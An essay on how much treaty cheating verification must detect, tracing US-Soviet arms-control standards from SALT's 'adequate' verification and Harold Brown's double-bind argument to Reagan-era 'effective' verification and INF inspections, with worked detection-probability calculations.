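# Adequate and effective verification: how much cheating a treaty must be able to detect, from nuclear arms control to AI agreements

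## What verification is and why the question of "enough" arises

Verification is the process by which one party to an agreement judges whether another party is keeping it. In arms control, the parties are states and the agreements limit weapons, for example by setting how many missiles each side may deploy, which types it must destroy, or where it may set off nuclear explosions. Specialists separate verification from monitoring, which means collecting information about what the other party is doing. Satellites and inspectors collect this information, and governments use it to judge whether the other party is complying.

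Most verification practice comes from treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, which monitored each other's forces through national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, used without entering the other side's territory. On-site inspection sends people to places on that territory under rules in the treaty. States fly satellites with or without a treaty because they want the intelligence anyway, but inspectors get in only because a treaty admits them.

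Neither method finds everything, so any government that signs a weapons treaty accepts some chance that the other side will cheat undetected. It has to decide how much risk to accept, and Americans have argued over that since the first strategic arms talks with Moscow at the end of the 1960s.

### The agreements

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a survey for the US Congress, traces how verification changed from one treaty to the next. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect an explosion from outside the other's borders. It did not ban underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections such a ban would need.

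The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) came next. SALT I, of 1972, comprised a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Launchers were easier to monitor than missiles because silos are large and fixed, while a spare missile can be stored in a shed. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described the choice to limit launchers instead of missiles or warheads as partly a reflection of what the two sides could monitor. The two sides relied on national technical means alone, and each promised not to interfere with the other's or to hide forces from them. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, also restricted changes to the weapons themselves. Similar weapons that fell under different limits had to look different from above. For example, a bomber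 that could carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles needed a visible feature distinguishing it from one that could not.

Large-scale inspection began with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged detailed data and inspected the bases that had housed the missiles, and each stationed inspectors permanently outside one missile assembly plant in the other's country. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads. Its inspectors could also visit suspect sites and check at short notice that a randomly chosen missile carried no more warheads than declared. It expired in December 2009.

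The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions. It limited each side to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on a single day, 31 December 2012. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that detailed checks were unnecessary because neither side had an interest in evading the terms. New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, brought back limits on deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, with a simpler inspection scheme than START I. Each side could make up to ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with non-deployed ones. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, reported that both sides were using their full quotas and had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications about their forces in about three years.

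### From treaty text to verdict

Woolf divides the work of verification into five steps: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

Verification depends on the treaty's language, because nobody can look for a violation without knowing what would count as one. START had 124 agreed definitions and New START had 90. The Moscow Treaty, by contrast, had no agreed way of counting warheads, so each side declared its own number, which even the full data from START inspections could not have confirmed. Because the treaty set no limit for any date before the last day of 2012, neither side could have broken it earlier. Good drafting can also make the later steps of verification easier. If a treaty requires both sides to keep all their restricted missiles at listed bases, a single missile seen elsewhere is evidence of a breach, and nobody has to count the whole force.

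Monitoring then supplies the raw data, which analysts sort, test for reliability and compare across sources. This takes judgment. When intelligence officers showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, the pictures meant little to an untrained eye. His adviser McGeorge Bundy recalled that the experts' conviction had settled the matter, and that Kennedy might well have doubted them had he not learned to trust them. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses this example to argue that leaders who must act on such evidence, and a public that must accept their decisions, usually cannot interpret it themselves.

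Evaluation is the step at which somebody decides whether the other side has complied. Ifft calls verification a judgment "made at the political level". Technicians cannot make it alone because sometimes the evidence is incomplete, and sometimes the evidence is clear but the treaty is ambiguous. SALT II, for example, banned each side from deliberately denying the other its telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a flight test, whenever the denial would impede verification. But the text did not specify which data verification needed, and left the testing country to decide what it could encrypt. Even if American analysts had established beyond doubt that a Soviet missile was transmitting in code, they would not have known whether this was a violation. That depended on how much of the data the United States needed, and on how much benefit of the doubt its leaders wished to give.

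Political pressure can also affect the evidence before leaders see it. A former member of the National Security Council staff, quoted by SIPRI, recalled that during the SALT I talks the staff had to adjust their projections of Soviet submarine and missile production so that Soviet proposals would fall in the middle of the range and look moderate. This is one participant's recollection, but it describes pressure to make an agreement look acceptable, whereas worries about biased verification usually concern governments that exaggerate cheating.

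The last step, resolution, covers what a state does once it suspects a breach. It can ask for an explanation through ordinary diplomacy or through a commission the treaty set up for the purpose. If the activity continues, the state can change its own forces or leave the treaty.

### What verification is for

According to Woolf, the purposes of verification are to detect violations, deter them and build confidence in the agreement. It can serve all three without providing certainty.

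Detection comes closest to needing certainty. But a state needs only timely evidence of violations that could seriously threaten its security, not a guarantee that no violation exists, which no inspectorate could give. Ifft recalls how long it took to persuade people that Iraq had no Scud missiles in 2003, even though Scuds are large and inspectors had unlimited access. Nuclear warheads are far easier to hide, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect anyone ever to certify with complete confidence that no undiscovered illegal warheads remain anywhere.

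A government thinking of cheating weighs the potential gains against the drawbacks, including the consequences of being caught, so it may be deterred even when detection is far from certain. A state that wants to conceal missiles may also have to build new facilities or alter old ones, and it may lose some confidence in the military value of weapons it has kept out of sight. SIPRI considers some uncertainty about monitoring capabilities a useful deterrent, but Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of SALT II, suspected that the Soviets underrated American monitoring and would have been more wary of cheating had they known more.

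Repeated verification builds confidence. Over fifteen years of START, American and Russian officials exchanged data, hosted each other's inspectors and settled questions about compliance, and many analysts cited this experience as their main reason for wanting the system to continue. Each side learned how the other's forces normally looked and behaved. That knowledge is useful even to a government that assumes it will miss some violations, because it makes anything unusual easier to notice.

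### Why states do not simply look harder

Even if certainty is out of reach, a cautious state might want as much monitoring as it can get. But the other side has to consent, and it has reasons to refuse. SIPRI observes that while the United States debated internally how little verification it could accept, the Soviet Union had to decide how much it would tolerate.

Soviet negotiators held that inspection without disarmament amounted to spying, and they had a point. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and each could survey all of the other's territory from the air. American leaders sincerely feared a surprise attack, but the United States also had the weapons at that time for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces, and it chiefly lacked accurate information about where the targets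 were. The same aerial photographs would have eased the American fear and helped locate those targets, and Moscow turned the proposal down.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about whether to settle controls or limits first. In the test ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American insistence on controls first to quarreling over whether to store a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear was still in the woods. SIPRI suggests an American could reply that there is little sense in shooting the bear before knowing whether the skin will keep. But it also sees merit in the Soviet position, because two sides already committed to a limit share an interest in finding the best checks available, whereas a side that wants perfect checks first may never get a treaty.

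Americans had reservations about inspections too. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, doubted that Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret aircraft works. When the Senate debated New START in 2010, some critics thought the treaty gave the United States too little information about Russian forces, and others thought it gave Russia too much about American ones. Each additional inspection right means giving up some secrecy, because the other side normally gets the same right. A government deciding whether a treaty provides enough verification must therefore also decide how much it is willing to reveal about itself.

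### The standard and the law

President Nixon gave an early answer in a secret letter of July 1969, *Letter From President Nixon to the Director*, to Gerard Smith, who headed both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American delegation to SALT. Nixon would accept limits on American forces only once he was sure that the United States could detect Soviet violations "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He conceded that complete assurance might be impossible, but the margin of uncertainty had to be reasonable, and he would decide what was reasonable. He wanted this assurance partly to spare the country and later presidents divisive disputes over Soviet compliance, and he thought it his duty to give the public persuasive evidence of compliance as well as of cheating. SIPRI traces the phrase "adequately verifiable" to Nixon's instructions to the delegation, though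 the July letter expresses the idea without using those words.

Congress wrote "adequate" verification into law in August 1977, in the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act Amendments of 1977*. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it considered the word less ambiguous. The ambiguity persisted into the next decade, when the Reagan administration revived "effective" as the name of a stricter standard. The 1977 text expressed the nonbinding sense of Congress that "adequate verification of compliance should be an indispensable part" of any arms control agreement. It also required the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to tell Congress how far existing national technical means could verify each element of a significant proposal. The director had to assume that the other side might use every form of concealment that the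 agreement did not expressly prohibit, and might change its standard practices in ways that made verification harder.

That pessimistic assumption remains in U.S. law, in *Verification of compliance*, section 2577 of Title 22. The Secretary of State, who took over the agency's functions when Congress abolished it, now has the duty to report, which covers nonproliferation agreements as well as arms control. The Secretary must report the degree to which the components of a concluded agreement can be verified, and any significant later loss in the American ability to verify them. The section no longer describes verification as an indispensable part of an agreement. In 1999 Congress also struck out the word "adequately", so the section now refers only to ensuring that agreements "can be verified". The law therefore requires the Secretary to report how verifiable an agreement is, but sets no minimum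 level.

The level comes from the practice of successive administrations. In Woolf's summary, the United States has deemed a treaty verifiable if it has high confidence that it would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to weaken the security of the other party. The standard has four parts:

- how large a violation must be before it matters
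- how likely the other party is to find it
- how soon it would find it
- what it could then do about it

How much verification is enough depends on how quickly a state can respond to cheating and how much cheating would matter. A state that can restore its position within a year can accept later warning than one that needs five years. Monitoring that would almost certainly miss one hidden missile may be good enough if it would take a hundred to matter. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, defended SALT II by linking the size of a violation to the chance of finding it. He argued that cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to be worth the risk.

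## Adequate verification and the double bind

Brown was defending a standard of adequate verification that he had inherited from the Nixon and Ford administrations. The official wording required American intelligence to detect, in time for an effective response, any cheating that would "pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance". SIPRI found this wording, or something very close to it, at the core of the official case for the SALT agreements.

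The Carter administration applied the standard to SALT II in February 1978, while the two governments were still negotiating. In its report to the Senate, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), officials conceded that the Soviet Union might get away with some cheating. They argued that this would not alter the strategic balance "in view of U.S. programs", meaning the weapons the United States remained free to develop and build, and that the United States would discover any larger violation in time to respond.

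In 1979 Brown turned the standard into an argument about Soviet incentives. He told the Senate that a "double bind" deterred the Soviet Union from cheating. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Soviet cheating can escape detection only if it is on a small scale.
2. Cheating on so small a scale has no military significance, so it is hardly worth the political risks.
3. The United States would detect any cheating serious enough to affect the military balance in time to act.
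4. Therefore cheating does not pay.

### Two meanings of "small"

The first and third premises are about monitoring, while the second is about military power. The argument uses one idea of size for both, but a violation small enough for satellites to miss is not necessarily small enough to leave the military balance unchanged.

The conclusion follows only if the smallest violation that the United States would reliably detect in time (D) is no larger than the smallest that would matter militarily (S). Every violation is then either too small to matter or large enough to be detected, and those from D up to S are both. If D is larger than S, the double bind gives no protection against Soviet violations between the two, which are large enough to matter and small enough to hide.

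Two supporters of SALT II, the psychologist Thomas Milburn and the political scientist Kenneth Watman, gave a figure for D in one case. In *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, they defended the treaty's monitoring but allowed that the Soviet Union might secretly deploy about 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) of a type it already had. That would exceed the treaty's ceiling of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers by about 4 per cent. The excess in warheads could be much larger, because the treaty let the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carry up to ten. The 100 hidden missiles might add anywhere from 100 to 1,000 warheads. Whether D lay below S therefore depended on which missiles the Soviet Union hid, and strategists disagreed about how many extra warheads would matter.

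A government that finds D above S can lower D by monitoring more closely, or raise S by building enough forces that the same cheating matters less. Negotiators can also lower D by choosing limits that are easier to check. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so SALT II counted missiles by type. Once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Analysts then had only to count launchers and watch flight tests.

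Senator John Glenn doubted that tests would reveal enough. In November 1977 he suggested to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that the Soviet Union could release four or five warheads in a test from a carrier built to hold 50 or more. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript, Vance answered that nobody would risk relying on a system they had never tested in that form. His reply preserves the double bind, but it relies on Soviet caution rather than on the United States' ability to detect the carrier's full capacity.

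### Cheating that is hard to see at any size

The first premise is most convincing for large objects. A missile submarine is more than 300 feet long, and its builders eventually have to bring it out of the shipyard. Even *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), the Heritage Foundation's sceptical review of the Soviet record under SALT I, accepted this point. It discussed some 150 new silos that American intelligence had spotted in 1973 and that Moscow said were launch control centres. Heritage found them suspiciously similar to missile silos, but thought it implausible that the Soviet Union would risk illegally installing 150 missiles when a programme of that size could not go undetected.

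A weapon's size is a poor guide to how easily its qualities can be observed. Cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, were the hardest case. SALT II's short-term protocol limited those on land and at sea to a range of 600 kilometres, yet the Mershon Center paper accepted that the United States could not verify the range of any cruise missile, because a military can rely on one without testing it near its full range. Observers also could not tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one by sight, or a thousand long-range missiles from a thousand short-range ones.

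The official assessment took a similar approach. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (October 1979) reported that, under existing Soviet practices, the United States could monitor most of the treaty's numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence. The committee found limits on quality far harder to monitor, though it thought most still allowed high to moderate confidence. Its confidence was low for some provisions. It added that these grades described only the uncertainty of monitoring and implied nothing about military significance, so in the terms used above, it graded D and left S to others.

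*The Battle over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979) is a pair of newspaper articles on opposite sides of the same dispute. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, called cruise missiles the critics' "favorite straw man". He granted that they were difficult to verify, but argued that the Soviet Union lagged too far behind to reach illegal levels before the treaty expired. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group opposed to the treaty, replied that satellite photographs could not show a cruise missile's range or warhead, or what was inside a building.

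Kupperman was right about the cameras. Bennett undercut his own case by writing that American satellites could capture details as small as a golf ball, when the Mershon Center paper put the limit set by the atmosphere at six inches to a foot. But Bennett's argument from Soviet backwardness did not need good cameras. It gave up the first premise for cruise missiles and relied on the second, because Bennett held that the Soviet Union could gain little from this kind of cheating whether anyone saw it or not. The argument would work only while the Soviet Union lagged behind.

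### What small cheating gains and what it risks

Brown's second premise mentions political risks because a planner does not know in advance whether cheating will stay hidden. Suppose a violation brings a gain G if it stays hidden and a loss C if the other side discovers it, and the chance of discovery is p. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if (1 − p)G is greater than pC, which means that p must be lower than G/(G + C). If the loss equals the gain, cheating is worthwhile on average when the chance of discovery is under 50 per cent, and if the loss is four times the gain, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

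This reasoning underlies a remark in the administration's 1978 report. American analysts called a chance of detection slightly below 50 per cent "low confidence". Officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the same chance would probably look like "high risk" to a Soviet planner, who could not be sure how good American monitoring was and had to make conservative assumptions. So the double bind can deter cheating even when D, as measured by a cautious American, is rather high. SIPRI warned against relying on such calculations, because nobody can quantify the political damage from exposure, and the simplifications that make game theory solvable leave it "hopelessly inadequate" for real cases.

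As the sum shows, the second premise assumes that discovery harms the cheater. The 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade both sides to test air-defence radars against ballistic missiles, and American analysts came to suspect that the Soviet Union was doing this with the radar of its SA-5 system. Moscow denied that it was turning air defences into missile defences. The activity stopped shortly after Washington complained. By then, according to the Heritage Foundation, which cited intelligence sources, the Soviet Union had run more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the information it wanted. If that account is right, the cheater kept G and suffered almost no penalty. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made the general point that an ability to detect violations would matter little if the United States lacked the will to pursue them.

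### How likely is a whole missile programme to escape?

For the third premise, that large cheating comes to light in time, the Mershon Center paper has the only worked calculation among the defences of SALT II discussed here. A new strategic weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment. The authors thought that the United States had a fair to excellent chance of noticing secret work at every stage except research. To be pessimistic, they set the chance of detection at each of the four visible stages at 0.5. A programme then escapes altogether only if it escapes four times:

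0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 0.06.

They considered 0.5 far too low and added that a major programme takes about ten years to go from research to deployment. They concluded that the chances of timely warning were "exceedingly high".

Multiplying the four numbers is valid only if the stages are independent, meaning that escaping detection at one stage does not change the chance of escaping at the next. Suppose a single cause, such as a concealment method unknown to the United States, could defeat American monitoring at all four stages. Let q be the probability that such a cause is present, and assume the stages are independent when it is absent. To keep the overall chance of detection at each stage at 0.5, as in the original calculation, the chance when the cause is absent must be 0.5/(1 − q). If q is 0.1, that chance is 0.56, and the programme escapes detection at all four stages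 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44⁴, or about 0.14.

| Chance of a common failure (q) | Chance that all four stages escape |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |

Better sensors do not fix this. If the chance of detection at each stage rises to 0.8, the chance of missing the cheating at every stage falls to 0.0016, or about one in 600, if the stages are independent. With q at 0.1, the chance is still about 0.10, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

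The size of q in 1979 is a matter of judgment. The Mershon Center paper stressed that American sensors overlapped and compensated for one another's weaknesses. Infrared works at night, and radar works through cloud. Cameras watched factories and silo fields, while radars, ships and aircraft followed the flight tests. A common failure would have had to defeat very different instruments at once, which argues for a small q.

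There are also reasons to think it was not zero. Kupperman pointed out that the Soviet Union had acquired the technical manual for the KH-11, reportedly the most advanced American photographic satellite, and so knew what it could see on each pass. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called some components of the monitoring system fragile. It warned that changes in Soviet practices, some of them legal under the treaty, could reduce confidence in the counts and, in combination, make limits on quality much harder to monitor. According to SIPRI, the analyst Amrom Katz argued that the United States had done well at finding Soviet missiles because the Soviet Union had not tried very hard to hide them, so American performance against a determined effort was unknown. SIPRI thought this reasoning led to endless suspicion, which is a fair objection to using it to judge whether Moscow was cheating.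 But Katz's argument is a sound criticism of the 0.5, because nobody can check that figure against experience when programmes that escape detection leave no record of it.

The calculation has two further limits, even if the stages are independent. First, the 0.06 figure counts detection at any stage as success, including deployment, the last. If deployment is too late for a response, only three stages count and the chance of escape doubles to 0.125. Second, the calculation covers only new weapons. Extra copies of an existing missile need no development or testing, so two stages remain and the chance of escape is 0.25. This fits the concession about 100 hidden ICBMs, which were to be of an existing type.

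### The listening posts in Iran

To verify a treaty, the Carter administration relied most on monitoring flight tests, and early in 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had tracked Soviet missile tests. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed senators on the loss in April. Senator Jake Garn of Utah said that nothing could make up for the posts and that a new treaty had become impossible to verify. A State Department spokesman answered that nothing Turner had said contradicted the administration's judgment that the treaty would be adequately verifiable.

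Brown then publicly estimated that recovering everything the posts had provided would take until 1983 or 1984, but that recovering enough to verify SALT II adequately would take about a year (The New York Times, *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80*, 1979). He did not think the interval would be decisive, because each new or modified Soviet missile needed about 20 test flights over several years. American systems might miss some flights and lose some data from others, but analysts would judge compliance from the whole series.

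If the remaining systems detected only one flight in five, at random, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, so the United States would almost certainly learn that a programme existed. But the treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM and treated a missile as new if it differed by 5 per cent in volume or performance, so analysts also needed to measure the missiles. According to Bennett, the Iranian posts had tracked tests at low altitude, and the facilities in Turkey were older and too far away to pick up some of the same data. Those data would be missing from every flight, so observing more flights would not fill the gap.

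Kupperman and Bennett disagreed about what the United States could still measure. Kupperman wrote that the loss had left the country virtually unable to verify the power of Soviet boosters and their throw-weight, the load a missile can carry towards its target. Bennett replied that a radar in the Aleutian Islands tracked the descending warheads, from which analysts could calculate throw-weight. He added that better equipment in Turkey, specially equipped U-2 aircraft and eventually more satellites would close the gap. Kupperman objected that Turkey would not let U-2s use its airspace without Soviet permission.

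Neither settled the matter, but the administration's position is fairly clear from Brown's estimate. By that estimate, adequate monitoring of new missiles was still most of a year away when Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. The administration could call the treaty verifiable only because it expected a Soviet missile programme to take longer than the repairs.

### Whether small violations add up

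The Heritage Foundation objected that a promise to detect major violations "in time" barely addressed incremental ones and their cumulative effect on the balance. The 1978 report to the Senate contained an answer. Officials argued that the probability of detecting that the other side is cheating rises markedly with the number of provisions it violates. If each of five violations has a 30 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, again assuming independence.

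But suppose that each of the five violations is three-tenths of S, the threshold of military significance, and that their effects add together. The total is then 1.5 times S. The United States will probably detect one of the five, but that violation is insignificant on its own and, under Brown's second premise, hardly matters. The administration's answer therefore works only if the United States treats a small detected violation as a sign of others that it has not found.

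The Mershon Center study similarly recommended that the United States look for patterns and trends, and act on suspicion without waiting for proof. But a government that follows this advice has to watch for violations that are worthless according to the double bind, whether or not small breaches matter in themselves.

The same difficulty arises within a single limit. If the Soviet Union hid ten missiles a year, it would have 100 hidden after ten years, although no single year's cheating would be worth a protest. For the third premise to hold, D has to be the amount of cheating the United States would notice if the cheating grew slowly, which may be larger than the amount it would notice in a sudden build-up.

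Some of the changes that most worried critics involved no violation, and so fell outside the double bind. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union to enlarge its missile silos by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that enlarging both depth and diameter by 15 per cent adds about 52 per cent to a silo's volume. The Soviet Union then replaced the SS-11 missile, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, and American intelligence found no silo enlarged beyond the limit. Kupperman saw a similar loophole in SALT II, which limited launchers but not how many missiles and warheads a country could produce and store. He feared that this would help the Soviet Union prepare a breakout, a rapid move beyond the treaty's limits, without cheating until the last moment.

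### "The alternative offered"

During the 1979 hearings a senator told Brown that his repeated use of the word "adequately" was bothersome. The senator suggested that Mrs Brown would be a little suspicious if her husband came home and told her he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that in that case, as in this one, it would "depend upon the alternative offered".

SIPRI pointed out that the senator had compared a standard of behaviour with a standard for monitoring behaviour. SALT II required full compliance, and "adequate" described only how well each side could check the other. Brown did not address this distinction. The double bind concerns what the Soviet Union could gain by cheating under a treaty, but he compared the treaty, including any undetected cheating, with having no treaty.

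SALT II does well in that comparison. Vance expected it to make the Soviet Union dismantle about 300 missiles and bombers. If the Soviet Union then hid 100 missiles, it would still have about 200 fewer weapons than before, although the hidden ones might be more modern than those it had scrapped. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that SALT II improved the United States' ability to monitor the forces it limited, because without the treaty the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked. The White House responded that the issue of verification had been "satisfactorily resolved", a stronger claim than the committee had made.

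Verification was not the deciding issue for some opponents. Kupperman wrote that a bad agreement is still bad even if it is wholly verifiable. Senator Barry Goldwater, vice chairman of the intelligence committee, found SALT II adequately verifiable but still intended to vote against it, according to Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*.

Brown's reply also implies a weaker standard than the official definition. If adequacy depends on the alternative, a treaty could be adequately verifiable even though the United States might miss militarily significant cheating, provided that having no treaty would be worse. Vance had come close to accepting this in November 1977. Discussing the protocol, which dealt with cruise missiles, he said that one might have to decide whether a treaty with some unverifiable elements was better than none. The 1978 report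 contains both tests: whether the United States would find significant cheating in time, and whether the agreement was "a net gain for U.S. security" compared with its absence. Officials maintained that SALT II as a whole passed both, so they never had to say what they would do with a treaty that passed only the second.

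## Effective verification and the case against ignoring small violations

Brown's argument stopped being official policy when Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. Under the old standard, the United States could miss any number of trivial breaches and still call a treaty adequately verifiable. Reagan's officials thought this too lenient. According to Woolf, they reasoned that the Soviet Union had shown it might break treaty provisions even when this created no military risk for the United States, and that the United States should be able to detect such breaches and respond to them. The administration's new standard, "effective verification", still required the United States to detect militarily significant violations in time, but also required it to detect smaller violations and discrepancies that might need a political response.

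Reagan spoke of a "pervasive pattern of Soviet noncompliance". The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quoted the phrase and complained that Washington had let violations pass since 1961. But General John Chain, who later led the Strategic Air Command, told senators that the Soviets had "complied with the large majority of the treaties", according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. Both men could have been right, since a state may keep most of its promises and repeatedly break a few. The argument over the new standard was about how much the broken ones should count.

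### Rostow's two principles

Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, shaped the standard early on with two principles, which SIPRI quotes. The first was that American negotiators would choose strategically important limits and then work out how to verify them, and would no longer confine themselves to what national technical means could detect. SALT I, by contrast, had limited launchers partly because satellites could count them.

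SIPRI remarked that Rostow's principle was essentially the Soviet position, since Moscow had always wanted to settle the limits before the checks. The resemblance is limited, because Soviet diplomats used this order to put off discussing inspection, whereas Rostow's principle would require the Soviet Union to accept whatever inspection a worthwhile limit needed.

Rostow's second principle called for provisions that would reveal real threats to American security in time and would also "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". Only the part about ambiguity was new, since the rest repeated the standard of the 1970s. Rostow thought that questions about compliance caused suspicion even when the two governments resolved them. SALT II invited such questions because it left each side to judge how much of its own missile telemetry it could encrypt.

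Administration officials suggested two remedies. One was to sign simpler agreements. The simplest limit is zero, which the INF Treaty later set for a whole class of missiles. Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, credits the total ban with making the treaty easier to verify. The other remedy was to ask the Soviet Union for more cooperation, which one official called a "litmus test" of its commitment to serious limits.

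Writing before the INF Treaty, SIPRI argued that a government that signed only agreements it could verify without ambiguity would have to give up on banning chemical weapons or all nuclear tests. It also thought Moscow would probably reject a demand for openness presented as a test of sincerity. Careful drafting can reduce ambiguity but never remove it, so someone still has to decide how much to tolerate. SIPRI asked, half in jest, when verification becomes "adequately effective".

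### The demand for inspectors

In practice, the change from "adequate" to "effective" verification meant a new emphasis on on-site inspection, according to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper. The demand for inspection was not new. SIPRI cites a count in which 20 of 22 American verification proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included some intrusive monitoring, and the proportions hardly changed between 1960 and 1980. Some of these proposals were insincere. Gerard Smith recalled that during SALT I Nixon told him to insist on inspection if the Soviets proposed to ban multiple warheads, although Nixon must have known they would almost certainly refuse.

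By 1987 Moscow had begun to accept inspection, and the United States scaled back its own demands. In August the administration dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of specified production, assembly, repair and storage sites, although the final treaty kept monitoring outside one assembly plant in each country. It also reduced its request for short-notice inspections from all relevant facilities to a few declared ones. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the INF talks opened in 1981, explained why in a speech that December. He said that only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American territory. The text of the speech is in the file holding the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee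 on Intelligence* (1988).

Inspection has limits even when both sides admit inspectors. Dewey, who wanted more inspection, conceded that the Soviet Union could hide an SS-20, the main missile at issue in the INF talks, in a tunnel or a moderately sized building, and could disguise a missile factory as an ordinary one. SIPRI used an experiment on students to raise another difficulty. Each supervisor oversaw two workers but could watch only one of them closely, and both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors later had to choose which worker needed closer watching, nearly all of them chose the one they had already been watching, who might have been working only because of the supervision. Arms inspection is a very different setting, but there too, good behaviour under observation is little evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

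### Why a small violation might matter

Under the double bind, small cheating is hardly worth the political risk, but that risk exists only if someone imposes it. In the previous section's calculation, the smaller the loss from exposure, the higher the chance of discovery must be to deter cheating. If the United States ignores small violations, that loss falls to zero, and any gain is worth having unless discovery is certain. A government that uses the double bind as a reason to ignore small breaches therefore weakens the double bind.

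Critics of the old standard usually argue that ignoring small violations shows a lack of resolve. In the version that SIPRI quotes, a state that tolerates non-adherence in small things may lose its "credibility in insisting on adherence in large". A cheater can try something minor, see whether a protest follows and decide what to try next. A related view in the debate of early 1984 was that the violations mattered less for their immediate military effect than for the expectations they set for future negotiations. If Washington let a practice continue for years and then objected, Moscow could reply that nobody had minded before.

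Small violations also did political damage. Woolf notes that the United States might suffer if the Soviet Union appeared to be breaking treaties at will, whatever the military effect. The damage at home was considerable. Dewey cites a 1986 Gallup poll in which 81 per cent of Americans believed that Moscow had not lived up to SALT II. Brown himself recognised the problem in discussing a proposed ban on producing explosive material for weapons. Monitoring that its supporters called adequate might have missed enough material for about 1,000 warheads a year. For an American president, Brown said, "the political problem is the real one", because admitting that monitoring could miss so much would probably reach the front page of The New York Times.

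These arguments are good reasons to respond to a small violation once it is known, but weaker reasons to look for every one, because a breach that Washington never notices does not test its resolve, and a breach that nobody hears of loses no votes. The argument from intent is a stronger reason to look. If small breaches reveal that a government is willing to cheat, finding them helps the other side judge what else it may be hiding, so closer monitoring is worthwhile even when the breaches themselves are harmless.

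The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is the standard example of a clear breach with little military value. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help direct interceptors against incoming missiles. Dewey puts the Krasnoyarsk radar about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, facing inward across some 3,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) dates the dispute over the radar from 1983 to 1993. Dewey counted it among the most serious Soviet violations and thought that such violations had often been militarily significant, but Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, calls it a clear-cut violation that was not militarily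 significant, in the sense of helping to shoot down American missiles.

Krasnoyarsk is good evidence of intent because a state would not build a radar that size in the wrong place by accident. Intent is harder to judge in most small violations. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reviewed the six breaches of the INF Treaty that the executive branch reported in 1993. In one, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times outside the repair and elimination sites where the treaty allowed it, though Moscow had notified Washington of the transits. In another, two missiles that should have been gone were still at a base. In a third, Soviet officials refused for ten days to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory, until the two sides changed the procedure. Hafemeister attributed most of this to sloppiness and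 disagreements over procedure.

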